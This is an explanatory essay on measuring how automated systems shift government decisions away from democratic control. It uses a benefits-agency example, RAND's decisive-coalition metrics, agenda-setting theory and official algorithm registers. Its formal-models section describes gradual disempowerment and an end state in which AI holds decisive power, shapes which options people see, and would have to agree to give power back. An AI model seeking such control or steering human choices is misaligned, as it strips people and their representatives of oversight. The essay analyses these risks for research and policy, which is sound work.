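# Measuring how far automated systems move government decisions away from democratic control

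## What counts as a decision, and as democratic control over it

Governments make enormous numbers of decisions about individual people, such as awarding a student grant, refusing a disability benefit, setting a tax bill or issuing a speeding fine. For most of the twentieth century, an official looked at the file before each decision. From the 1960s, public bodies handed parts of that work to computers. Early machines stored records and printed letters, and later ones applied the rules to each case. Newer systems also score claimants for risk and draft text for officials.

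In a democracy those officials act for the voters, though several steps removed from them. Software can therefore change both how the work gets done and how much say the voters' representatives have over the result. It is fairly easy to measure the software's share of the work but much harder to find out whether anyone elected can still steer the outcome, so it is tempting to use the first as a substitute for the second.

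A decision is a choice that settles a case (whether a claimant receives a benefit) or a policy (who should be entitled to it). The *locus of decision* is the person, group or system whose choice settles the matter. The name on a decision letter is a poor guide to the locus, because a minister's name can appear on thousands of letters the minister has never seen.

### From the voter to the caseworker

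Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation, in which people at each stage hand tasks to others and keep the right to ask what was done. In the parliamentary system Mark Bovens describes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), voters delegate their sovereignty to members of parliament, who leave most executive business to ministers, who pass most of it to civil servants and more or less independent agencies. The officials at the end of the chain issue licences, pay subsidies and impose fines. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparative study of all 17 West European parliamentary democracies, distinguishes a further step, delegation within the cabinet. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, with caseworkers answering to their agency, the agency to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of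 parliament to voters at the next election.

A hypothetical benefits agency in a parliamentary democracy makes 100,000 decisions a year on claims for a means-tested benefit. Of these, 60,000 are fully automated, meaning that the agency issues them without anyone examining the individual case. In another 30,000, a model recommends an outcome and a caseworker signs. This is *decision support*, in which a system recommends, scores or ranks, and a person formally decides. Caseworkers make the remaining 10,000 alone.

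| Point of entry | Who formally holds the authority | What software might do at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Parliament and the minister | Draft the clause that defines "income", or estimate its cost |
| Building the system | The agency's management, under the minister | Fix in code how to average irregular earnings |
| Shortlisting | The agency's management | Sort claims into those that go straight through and those that a caseworker sees |
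| Recommending | The caseworker | Propose "refuse", with a score |
| Deciding | The agency | Grant or refuse, and send the letter |
| Hearing the appeal | An objections officer, then a court | Sort the objections and draft replies |

A careless choice about how software averages earnings can affect all 90,000 claims it processes, whereas a careless caseworker affects only their own files. The people handling individual claims may never notice that someone made a choice.

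Shortlisting is easy to overlook because it does not settle any claim. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how it works at the Dutch tax authority, where the computer decides about 90 per cent of some 11 million returns a year. Fraud-risk rules in the system select the rest for an official, who has real discretion over those returns but no say in which ones are selected.

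### How much of the work the machine does

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. A single decision contains several such functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts them into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. For a benefit claim, that means fetching the claimant's earnings from the tax office, working out the entitlement, choosing to grant or refuse the claim, and paying. An organisation can automate each of the four to a different degree.

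Engineers often describe the degree of automation using a ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At the bottom, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, the computer carries out the option unless the person objects within a limited time. At the top, it acts without regard to the person. The two middle steps look alike on an organisation chart but differ a good deal in practice. When one of the agency's caseworkers is off sick, a claim is held up if the caseworker must approve the recommendation, but the recommendation goes through if the caseworker can only object before a deadline.

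The scale also shows that a phrase like "60 per cent automated" is loose, because the figure depends on which decisions count as automated. The invented agency's *automation rate*, its fully automated decisions divided by all decisions of the same kind in the same period, is 60 per cent. In the same year, the figure rises to 90 per cent if it includes every decision in which a model at least recommended the outcome, and it may well reach 100 per cent if it also includes those in which a computer fetched the earnings data. Statutes on automated decisions set their own thresholds as well.

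Such scales call for caution for two reasons. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the caseworker who signs 30,000 recommendations now has a different job. Jamieson and Skraaning, writing on human factors research, agree with a critic of these models that they may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level on the scale shows how designers divided the work, but researchers have to observe caseworkers to learn how closely they read the files.

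Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, doubt that "fully automated" has a clear meaning, because some responsible human always controls the automation. They add that the label is a bad guide to importance, since a risk score that merely informs a criminal court may deserve more attention than fully automatic translation of company news for a financial newspaper. They are right about importance, but their doubt about meaning has less force if the test is whether a person examined the individual case, because an agency can check that in its own records regardless of who controls the system as a whole.

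### From the street to the screen to the system

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky defined *street-level bureaucrats* as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens get. He argued that their daily routines in effect become the policy. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis followed two Dutch services over several decades to study how computers affected that discretion.

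Officials once awarded student grants by personal judgement. They knew many of the applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They might award a young woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department turned down a student after seeing him arrive by car. Computers came in during the mid-1960s. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the official still formally assessed each application but could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in fine detail, and clerks typed in forms while the computer decided. In this *screen-level* bureaucracy, a person examined the case only if the student lodged an objection. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too. In the resulting *system-level*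 bureaucracy, the remaining staff design and maintain the system, manage production, or deal with questions and complaints.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. After the reform a camera recorded the number plate and a central collection agency sent out a fixed fine, with no human involvement unless the driver appealed. Under the old system a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this.

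Bovens and Zouridis find that when computers replaced caseworkers, discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees. Someone has to decide what a vague term means before a computer can apply it. The student finance system, for instance, contained a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. An official who misreads a rule does so one case at a time, but designers in effect write the general rule, so Bovens and Zouridis treat this discretion as a matter of political control more than of legality. Ministers and members of parliament had approved the legal changes and the spending on computers, but they never explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable.

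The original claim covers only large "decision-making factories" that apply a legal framework to thousands of similar cases, and it leaves out teaching, nursing and most police work. Later evidence from such organisations is mixed. Zouridis and colleagues found that the shift had gone further at the Dutch fines agency, where a small team of developers had no formal power to decide anything but still steered much of what the software did. But they also report work by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in such organisations keep room for interpretation and that computers conceal it from managers and lawyers. For example, a caseworker who knows which entry triggers a refusal can choose what to enter. On either account, the organisation chart stays the same, and ministers and senior managers formally approve each new application.

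### What it takes to hold someone to account

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. Bovens narrows it to a relationship between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a parliamentary committee, and sets three conditions:

- **Information.** The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
- **Debate.** The forum can question the actor and pass judgement on the answers.
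- **Consequences.** The actor may suffer, or benefit, from that judgement.

Accountability requires only that consequences be possible, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman often cannot punish an agency but can report to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also gives these three steps as the usual breakdown, so the definition is fairly safe to build on.

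It is also demanding. If the invented agency published its entire decision code, that would be useful and would meet part of the first condition, but it would not oblige anyone to answer questions or expose anyone to consequences. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a prerequisite for accountability. A court hearing an appeal may well meet all three conditions, since it can demand reasons, test them and overturn the decision. But the accountability it provides is legal, and a claimant can win without parliament learning anything about the other 99,999 cases.

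*Democratic accountability* requires officials to explain their decisions to a forum that can question them and impose consequences, in a chain of accountability that ends with the voters. Bovens proposes judging an arrangement by how far it enables democratically legitimate bodies to monitor and evaluate what the executive does, and to make it change course. Drawing on a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into government IT projects, Zouridis and colleagues judged that political control of IT specialists was still quite limited, but noted that nobody had yet explored the question systematically.

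### Work, authority and control

Automation, delegation and loss of democratic control can each occur without the others. Automation changes who does the work, and delegation changes who holds the authority. Democratic control depends on whether the voters' representatives can still learn of an outcome, contest it and change it.

The invented agency could operate in two countries with the same automation rate, 60 per cent, and the same legal powers for the minister. In the first country, a parliamentary committee receives the decision rules in plain language every year, calls in the agency's chief designer, and last spring had the formula for irregular earnings rewritten. In the second, a contractor treats the formula as a trade secret, the minister cannot explain it, and changing it would mean buying a new system. Representatives in the second country have lost control over much of the benefit,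 but the automation rate does not show this loss.

Democratic control can also be weak where nothing is automated. The old Dutch grants office had an automation rate of zero, yet parliament had not voted for its rule about sewing. Whether computers have on balance strengthened or weakened parliaments is disputed.

Democratic control can also be lost while a person still signs every decision. Loi and Spielkamp, who use "delegation" more broadly to mean handing any task to a machine, describe an employee in a personnel department who rates job applicants with software. She has had too little training to know its limits, management urges her to use it for every case, and she has no time to do otherwise. If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, even her honest answer will be worth very little, and the managers who left her in that position owe the applicant no explanation. Something similar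 could be true of all the agency's 30,000 signed recommendations or of none of them, and nobody could tell which from the signatures.

Loi and Spielkamp also imagine a company whose software makes better public decisions than the government's own principles would have produced, while the government has no idea how it works. They draw on a theory of democracy in which answering to the governed is part of self-government itself. On that theory, the better decisions do not make up for the loss of accountability, though someone who values accountability only for its results might accept the arrangement.

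Nobody can observe democratic control directly, so anyone who wants to track it has to use *indicators*, each of which is a measured quantity that serves as a sign of something unobservable. A *composite index* is a single score made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept its makers claim it does. The 60 per cent figure has good validity as an indicator of who does the agency's casework, but very little as an indicator of lost democratic control, because it is the same in both countries.

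## Formal models of who holds the power to decide

Elections are the most visible reason governments answer to citizens, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it may matter more that states cannot function without their citizens. Governments need people to earn taxable income, serve in the police and the army, and write and apply the law. People can refuse, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

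### Governments that need people less

Advanced AI could weaken each kind of dependence. If AI systems came to do much of a country's work, the government would get its revenue from their profits and have less reason to care whether citizens were educated and productive. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, and a government cannot badly harm the population from which it recruits them. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove much of this restraint. AI might also draft and interpret statutes and eventually judge cases, until people could no longer follow the law without a machine's help.

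Government decisions could move away from democratic control without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI because rival states do, because it makes administration cheaper, and because software under the government's control does not take bribes or build a power base of its own. Each step could improve public services. Elections would continue, but a government that ignored voters would have less to lose. Taxing AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs could also backfire, because citizens would depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

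History makes the argument plausible but doesn't settle it. The sociologist Charles Tilly held that states became more responsive partly because they needed their people's labour, taxes and military service. "Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, tend to be more independent of their citizens. But *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum essay that shares the worry, concedes that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may do most damage where accountable institutions have yet to form. If so, an established democracy living on AI revenue would be safer than the comparison with rentier states suggests.

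Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the process, and they list some political indicators: the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it; the role of AI in legal work, policymaking and the security services; and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Only the last indicator comes close to democratic control, and they offer no method for measuring it. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

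### Counting the coalitions that can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, have tried to measure something narrower that can at least be calculated. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, starts from social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual inputs such as votes or preferences into a collective outcome (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

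The central idea is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement settles the outcome, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would no longer be decisive without any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

For example, a doctor, an economist and a councillor choose the site of a new public clinic by majority vote. Any two of them can decide, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions, all human. If an AI system replaces the economist, there are still three minimal decisive coalitions of two members each, but only the doctor and the councillor form one without the AI.

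Next, the AI gets a second vote, and a decision requires three of the four votes. The doctor and the councillor have only two votes between them, so they can no longer decide anything without the AI. The AI cannot decide alone either, but it needs only one of them to agree.

The *Banzhaf index*, an older measure of voting power that is not among RAND's three metrics, puts a number on this imbalance. To calculate it, one lists every coalition with enough votes to win and asks which members are critical, meaning that the coalition would lose if they left. If *c* is the number of coalitions in which a member is critical, that member's share of the power is:

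*member's c ÷ sum of every member's c*

On this panel three coalitions can win: the AI with the doctor, the AI with the councillor, and all three together. The AI is critical in all of them. The doctor is critical only in the pair with the AI, because when all three agree, the AI and the councillor have enough votes without the doctor. The councillor is likewise critical only in the pair with the AI. Of the five critical appearances, the AI has three (60 per cent) and the doctor and the councillor have one each (20 per cent each).

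| Clinic panel | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Without AI | AI's Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, economist, councillor: 1 vote each | 2 of 3 | Any two members | 3 | No AI member |
| Doctor, councillor, AI: 1 vote each | 2 of 3 | Any two members | 1 | 33% |
| Doctor and councillor: 1 each; AI: 2 | 3 of 4 | AI + doctor; AI + councillor | 0 | 60% |
| Doctor and councillor: 1 each; AI: 3 | 3 of 5 | AI alone | 0 | 100% |

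A member's voting power can grow faster than its share of the votes. Over the three panels with an AI member, the AI's share of the votes rises from 33 to 50 to 60 per cent, while its Banzhaf share rises from 33 to 60 to 100 per cent. Moon and Boudreaux hope their metrics will help people notice this kind of acceleration.

They identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. *Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people take part in decisions, as when no caseworker examines the 60,000 claims at the invented benefits agency. *AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain the power to decide. Both happened when the AI took the economist's seat. *AI agenda control* means that AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

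### The end state

An AI with three of five votes forms the only minimal coalition. Moon and Boudreaux formally describe the end state of agency erosion as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, and they propose tracking how far a society is from that state.

In social choice theory, Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He proved that if such a rule works for every possible set of preferences, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how members rank those two, then one member is decisive for every choice. Power need not rest with one person, however, because a group can use majority rule, which has no dictator but sometimes produces inconsistent rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists now study what a group gains and gives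 up by relaxing such conditions.

An end state with just one minimal coalition is not a reliable warning on its own, because a panel of three people that must decide unanimously has only one, and so does an absolute monarchy. Analysts therefore have to check who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. The structure also does not make the loss of democratic control permanent. Many absolute monarchs lost their power, so a claim of permanence needs a separate argument.

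### Power without a vote

Suppose 50 sites are available for the clinic. An AI system with no vote shortlists three, and the original panel of a doctor, an economist and a councillor picks one by majority. The vote count is the same as before the AI arrived, with three minimal coalitions, all human, even though the AI has ruled out 47 sites. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

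RAND treats agenda control as a separate mechanism and recommends benchmarks that show when AI shapes the alternatives people see. However, its three metrics all describe coalitions, so they capture the effect of a shortlist only if the analyst counts shortlisting as part of the decision. If so, a site needs both a place on the shortlist and two votes. The winning coalitions are then the AI with any two of the three people, which are the minimal ones, and the AI with all three. The AI is critical in all four of these coalitions and each person in two, which gives the AI 40 per cent of the power and each person 20 per cent. The same arrangement therefore gives the AI either no power or the largest share, depending on where the analyst thinks the decision begins.

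Even the 40 per cent figure is rough, because the calculation treats each site as a separate yes-or-no question and ignores the quality of the sites the AI left out. If all 47 missing sites were on a flood plain, the panel has lost very little.

Work on legislatures shows how powerful an agenda setter can be. Suppose a doctor, an economist and a councillor are voting on three sites. The doctor ranks them Harbour, Market, Station. The economist's order is Market, Station, Harbour, and the councillor's is Station, Harbour, Market. One majority prefers Harbour to Market, another prefers Market to Station, and a third prefers Station to Harbour. Someone who has no vote but sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. To get Harbour, the agenda setter first puts Market against Station. Market wins and then loses to Harbour. Other orders would produce Market or Station.

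Voters who look ahead can spoil that plan. The economist, who likes Harbour least, could vote for Station in the first round so that Station goes on to beat Harbour. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues analyse a setting in which everyone knows everyone's preferences and the agenda setter has no vote. They find that the setter still gains dictatorial power if the setter can choose proposals in real time and preferences meet a condition called manipulability. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002) analyse a process in which members take turns making proposals and each successful proposal replaces the one before. They similarly find that, under a variety of conditions, whoever proposes last is effectively a dictator.

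These results apply to some uses of AI much better than to others. A clinic panel that receives one shortlist, and can ask to see the other 47 sites, is far from meeting the theorems' conditions. An AI adviser that drafts a new compromise after every round of discussion is closer, though finding out whether it steers the result would require records of actual drafting and advice. The agenda setter in the theorems also has preferences about the outcome. Shortlisting software may only apply criteria that managers chose, as the fraud-risk rules at the Dutch tax authority do, in which case whoever wrote the criteria largely controls the agenda.

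### When the formal rule is a poor guide

Moon and Boudreaux claim that agency erosion is measurable across domains. That is true wherever someone can write down the decision rule, which is easy for a court or committee but difficult for much of government. On paper, a minister with sole authority to approve a policy is decisive alone, even if the minister always follows the same adviser. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI in much the same way, for advice on what to legislate, how to word it and even what the current law is.

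The 30,000 signed recommendations at the benefits agency raise the same difficulty. Each needs a caseworker's signature, so a count of formal coalitions assigns the same power to a caseworker who signs everything as to one who reads every file. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a fear that people will become thoughtless "approvers", and such a count would not detect that change.

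Formal voting power can differ greatly from actual power. Suppose an AI, a doctor and a councillor each have one vote on a panel that decides by majority, and the doctor always votes as the AI does. Each member formally has a third of the power. If the doctor is simply following the AI, the AI controls two of the three votes and the councillor's vote never affects the outcome. But matching votes do not prove that the doctor is following the AI, because both may be reading the evidence correctly. A seeded-error test, which gives reviewers recommendations known to be wrong, can help separate the two explanations.

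Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He gives most weight to the trend, because thousands of individually sensible decisions to delegate could add up to nobody really deciding. These measures would usefully supplement the coalition counts, but they require data on behaviour, which can't be derived from the formal voting rule.

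Counting AI members one by one can also mislead. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that decisions once made by millions of different people may in effect come from a few AI models. If two copies of one model sit on the clinic panel with the councillor, the standard count gives the councillor a third of the power, but if the copies always vote together, the councillor has none. Disciplined political parties cause the same problem among humans, but an analyst generally knows who belongs to which party, while two agencies may not know that their suppliers use the same model.

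Analysts must also decide who counts as a member of the deciding coalition. The software that issues the agency's 60,000 automated decisions applies rules that designers, lawyers and IT specialists wrote. If those people count, the coalition is still human, though smaller and harder for the public to see; if not, the software appears to have taken over the power to decide.

Human control and democratic control can also differ. The councillor is the only elected member of the clinic panel. If the AI had replaced the councillor instead of the economist, every figure in the table would be the same, but voters would have lost their only representative. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales notes a similar difference between a cruel dictator losing control of society and people losing democratic control. To measure democratic control, an analyst would have to record which members answer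 to voters and how.

### A minimum role for people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider setting a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each area requires for legitimacy and the ability to reverse course. The two also suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition make-up as one dimension of AI risk.

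The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its wording. A requirement that every decisive coalition include at least one person would permit the panel on which the AI has two votes, even though the people there can settle nothing without it. A stricter rule, requiring that people always be able to settle the matter without any AI, would forbid that panel but still allow an AI with one vote out of three. Neither rule would restrict an AI that only draws up the shortlist, unless it also covered that stage, and neither would ensure that an inattentive caseworker reads the file.

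RAND also wants tests of how AI affects human decision-making. Developers and governments already assess new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but Moon and Boudreaux point out that these evaluations do not cover structural effects on who decides. In June 2026 Boudreaux said RAND was still developing what it calls *agency audits*, which governments, companies and researchers could use with each new model.

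An audit of the model alone could establish only part of its influence on decisions, because the same model might correct spelling in one ministry and choose which policy options reach the minister in another. Boudreaux mentions assessing models in different decision-making contexts, and for public bodies the context probably matters more than the model. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend tracking the human share of decisive coalitions over time, because a gradual change may include no single step that looks alarming.

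### Whether people could take decisions back

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from the end state. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. At a benefits agency whose managers can still switch off the software, the loss of skills and the cost of removal are the more immediate problems.

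Some other formal models deal with the loss of skill. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) treats human capability and delegation as two linked quantities that change over time. It assumes that people need both existing capability and practice to learn, and that they forget what they do not use. Delegation reduces practice, so people can lose the capability they would need to relearn the task. The model has a critical threshold for this loss, but it is calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. Whether public administration has such a threshold, and where it might lie, remains open.

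*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models knowledge across a whole community. In the model, good decisions draw on both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and reliance on AI can erode the shared knowledge. In a benefits agency, for example, caseworkers know how the courts interpret "income" and learn how a particular claimant earns it. If they stop working through the hard cases, the agency may have nobody left to teach new caseworkers.

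In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution against assuming that delegation leads to permanent loss of control. People may hand over a task and still keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, permanent disempowerment requires a transfer of important authority, then an erosion of meaningful human agency, and finally the loss of any realistic way to restore it. Each step needs its own evidence, which is a good reason to measure directly whether people can regain control rather than infer it from the number of automated decisions.

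Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which they say requires maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate together. The benefits agency could begin by calculating how many staff it would need. If a trained caseworker can decide 1,000 claims a year, the agency would need 60 more caseworkers to take back the 60,000 automated claims. Managers could also switch the software off for a week, have staff decide a sample of claims and compare the results with past decisions.

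Such a drill would test whether the agency can do the casework, but not whether parliament can change the policy, which may depend on who owns the code and whether anyone in government understands it.

### AI as the decision rule

In RAND's model, an AI system can be a member of the group that decides. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a deployed system as a *social choice function*, a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome. Researchers can then examine how the outcome changes when the preferences of the people affected change. This description often fits fully automated benefit decisions better, because the software decides each claim alone.

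Bachmann and colleagues also identify points in a system's development where the people affected could have a say. The first is the decision whether to build a system for the purpose at all. Later points are the choices of data, the labels people attach to it, the model's design and the goals of its training. Few members of the public could choose a model design, but they may well have views on how easy its decisions should be to explain, and representatives with technical expertise could act for them. The Dutch politicians in Bovens and Zouridis's study missed the first of these points because they never explicitly debated the move to automation.

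This approach distinguishes the two hypothetical countries whose benefits agencies have the same automation rate. Counting the decisive coalitions in individual claims could give the same result in both countries, but testing whether elected representatives can change the formula for irregular earnings would give different results.

Bachmann and colleagues provide a framework for such tests but do not test any government. They also say that democratic government involves more than adding up preferences. An analyst would still need to know whose preferences should count and how much, which the researchers think people should settle democratically. To test a real agency, the analyst would first have to find out which systems it uses and which decisions those systems affect.

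## Official counts of automated systems and automated decisions

An *algorithm register* is a published list of the automated systems that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish one in September 2020, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, and many national governments have since built their own. Sweden's state auditors have counted decisions instead of systems, by asking agencies how many their computers made in a year. The agencies made 121 million fully automated decisions in 2019 and used no AI for any of them, so a register limited to AI would have included none of the systems that made those decisions.

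### What agencies have to list

The American federal inventory covers AI *use cases*, meaning specific situations in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or provide a benefit to the public. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the rules. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report their use cases once a year and post the part that can be made public on their websites. They must include systems at every stage from development to retirement, even those built by contractors or embedded in other software.

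For each use case, the agency describes the problem it wants the AI to solve, the benefits it expects and what the system produces. It also reports the stage of development, who built the system, what data went into it and whether it handles personal information. If the system is in full use and the agency classes it as high-impact, the agency must answer further questions about testing, monitoring, independent review, staff training and whether people can appeal the outcome.

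No question covers how many decisions the system affects. If the invented benefits agency were American, it would file one entry for its model that recommends outcomes in 30,000 claims, just as it would for a model that did so in 30. The question about appeals is multiple choice, so the agency can report that an appeal process exists without saying how many people used it or won.

The inventory has substantial exclusions. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not file one, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Most research is also exempt, but an agency must list a research project if its AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. Agencies may withhold entries from the public version where the law allows, but not to conceal inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. They can also report each of 20 common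 uses only once, however many offices rely on it. One of the 20 is writing first drafts of briefings, so an agency where every policy adviser uses AI for this might add only one line to its inventory.

Britain's register uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, in phases, and wants to extend the duty to other public bodies. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any tool, in pilot or full use, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with the public. Scoring and sorting cases count as significant influence, as does deciding them. Software that shortlists tax returns for inspection would therefore normally need a record, and software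 that assigns claims to caseworkers by complexity might need one too.

The British rules cover AI, statistical models and other "complex algorithms", but they leave out most tools that inform policy in general. A department needs no record for a model that forecasts total demand for a benefit, even if ministers use the forecast to set the rate, but it does need one for a tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation. Departments can withhold any information they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, although the government expects that they will rarely keep a tool's existence secret.

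Departments face mild pressure to file. Those seeking approval for some kinds of spending must explain how they are meeting the commitment, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection.

The Dutch government opened its national register in December 2022. Its publication standard has sections on general information, responsible use, how the system functions, and metadata. Public bodies may list a system before they start using it but do not have to. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a review of registers around the world for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body, found that Dutch registers usually have space for a system's legal basis and often describe the people who oversee it. For a parliament, the legal basis may well be the most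 useful part of an entry, because it identifies the law that members could amend.

| Register | What belongs in it | Examples of what it can miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | AI use cases at any stage | Defence, intelligence, most research, software that is not AI | 3,611 for 2025 |
| UK ATRS records | Tools in pilot or use that influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly | Police tools, models for general policy | 125 by April 2026 |
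| Dutch national register | Algorithms at national and local public bodies | Systems at the many municipalities that have not filed | 347 in 2024 |

These totals are not comparable. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the 3,611 American use cases were in use or on trial. The rest would not need a record in Britain, which requires one only once a pilot begins.

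Canada also has a register. It is one of 17 registers, inventories and international collections compared in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), the widest comparison so far. Das and Guha gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the questions on each form into 23 common fields. Most registers had fields for a basic description of the system, but few had fields for appeals, risks, legal bases or outside evaluation.

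Das and Guha also separate two reasons for a blank. Either the form has no question about the information, or the agency leaves the question unanswered. A parliament could fix the first problem by changing the form, but the second requires someone to follow up with the agency. Longer forms often had many blanks, so a government that only adds questions may learn little more.

### Missing entries

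The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed 36 countries and found that 35 used AI somewhere in government. Das and Guha note that only three of the 36 had a mandatory list of use cases, and another ten had lists that relied on voluntary contributions. Even a mandatory list can stay short for years if nobody enforces the requirement.

In March 2024, a month after the British government announced that the ATRS would become mandatory, the register held only seven records, according to Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024). The legal charity complained that the register contained very few of the tools public authorities were using. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts the number of records at 125 by April 2026. British departments are very unlikely to have adopted tools at anything like that rate. The government had told them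 to map what they already used, and it promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. It kept that promise, so the rise mostly reflects compliance with the publication requirement.

The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, and the police have no duty to file. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was asked for all police submissions, its *Response* listed two. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping its records accurate and complete, but no outside body checks what departments enter. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) describes the British system as self-declared transparency without review or verification.

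Outside checks in the Netherlands have found that public registers omit many government systems. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the public register listed only 5 per cent of the AI systems that central government bodies reported to it. An earlier Dutch study, which Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that more than half of the country's municipalities had registered nothing. Registers didn't match even for Amsterdam, the most enthusiastic city. GPAI found four systems in the city's own register and 41 under Amsterdam in the national one. Only two appeared in both, so the city's register omitted at least 39.

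Omissions from official counts may well be concentrated among the systems that matter most, so an analyst can't safely estimate the total by scaling up the count as if agencies left out systems at random. According to Peljto and colleagues, Cath and Jansen found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered largely uncontentious uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Even a complete list of low-stakes tools, such as those for parking, would give voters very little information about the state's power over them.

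The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems but puts those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section the public cannot see, so a public count would leave them out. There are good reasons for some secrecy, such as stopping smugglers from learning how to avoid a search. But a wrong decision in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, and elected representatives would need some other way to examine the systems.

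GPAI found 83 registers worldwide, counting those under construction or already shut down. Of these, 75 were active, including 37 in the United States and 14 in the Netherlands. Most gave the system's name and purpose, but relatively few gave information about accountability. Most registers listed only a few systems, so GPAI concluded that governments under-register their systems. One Colombian dashboard went offline in May 2023 because the government had not renewed the software licence needed to display it.

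The reviewers also had a checklist of things a register could disclose, and they found no examples of 11 of them. One was whether officials ever revoke or annul a decision made with the system. This would have been one of the most useful items for measuring control, because it would give some sign of whether officials correct the system's mistakes.

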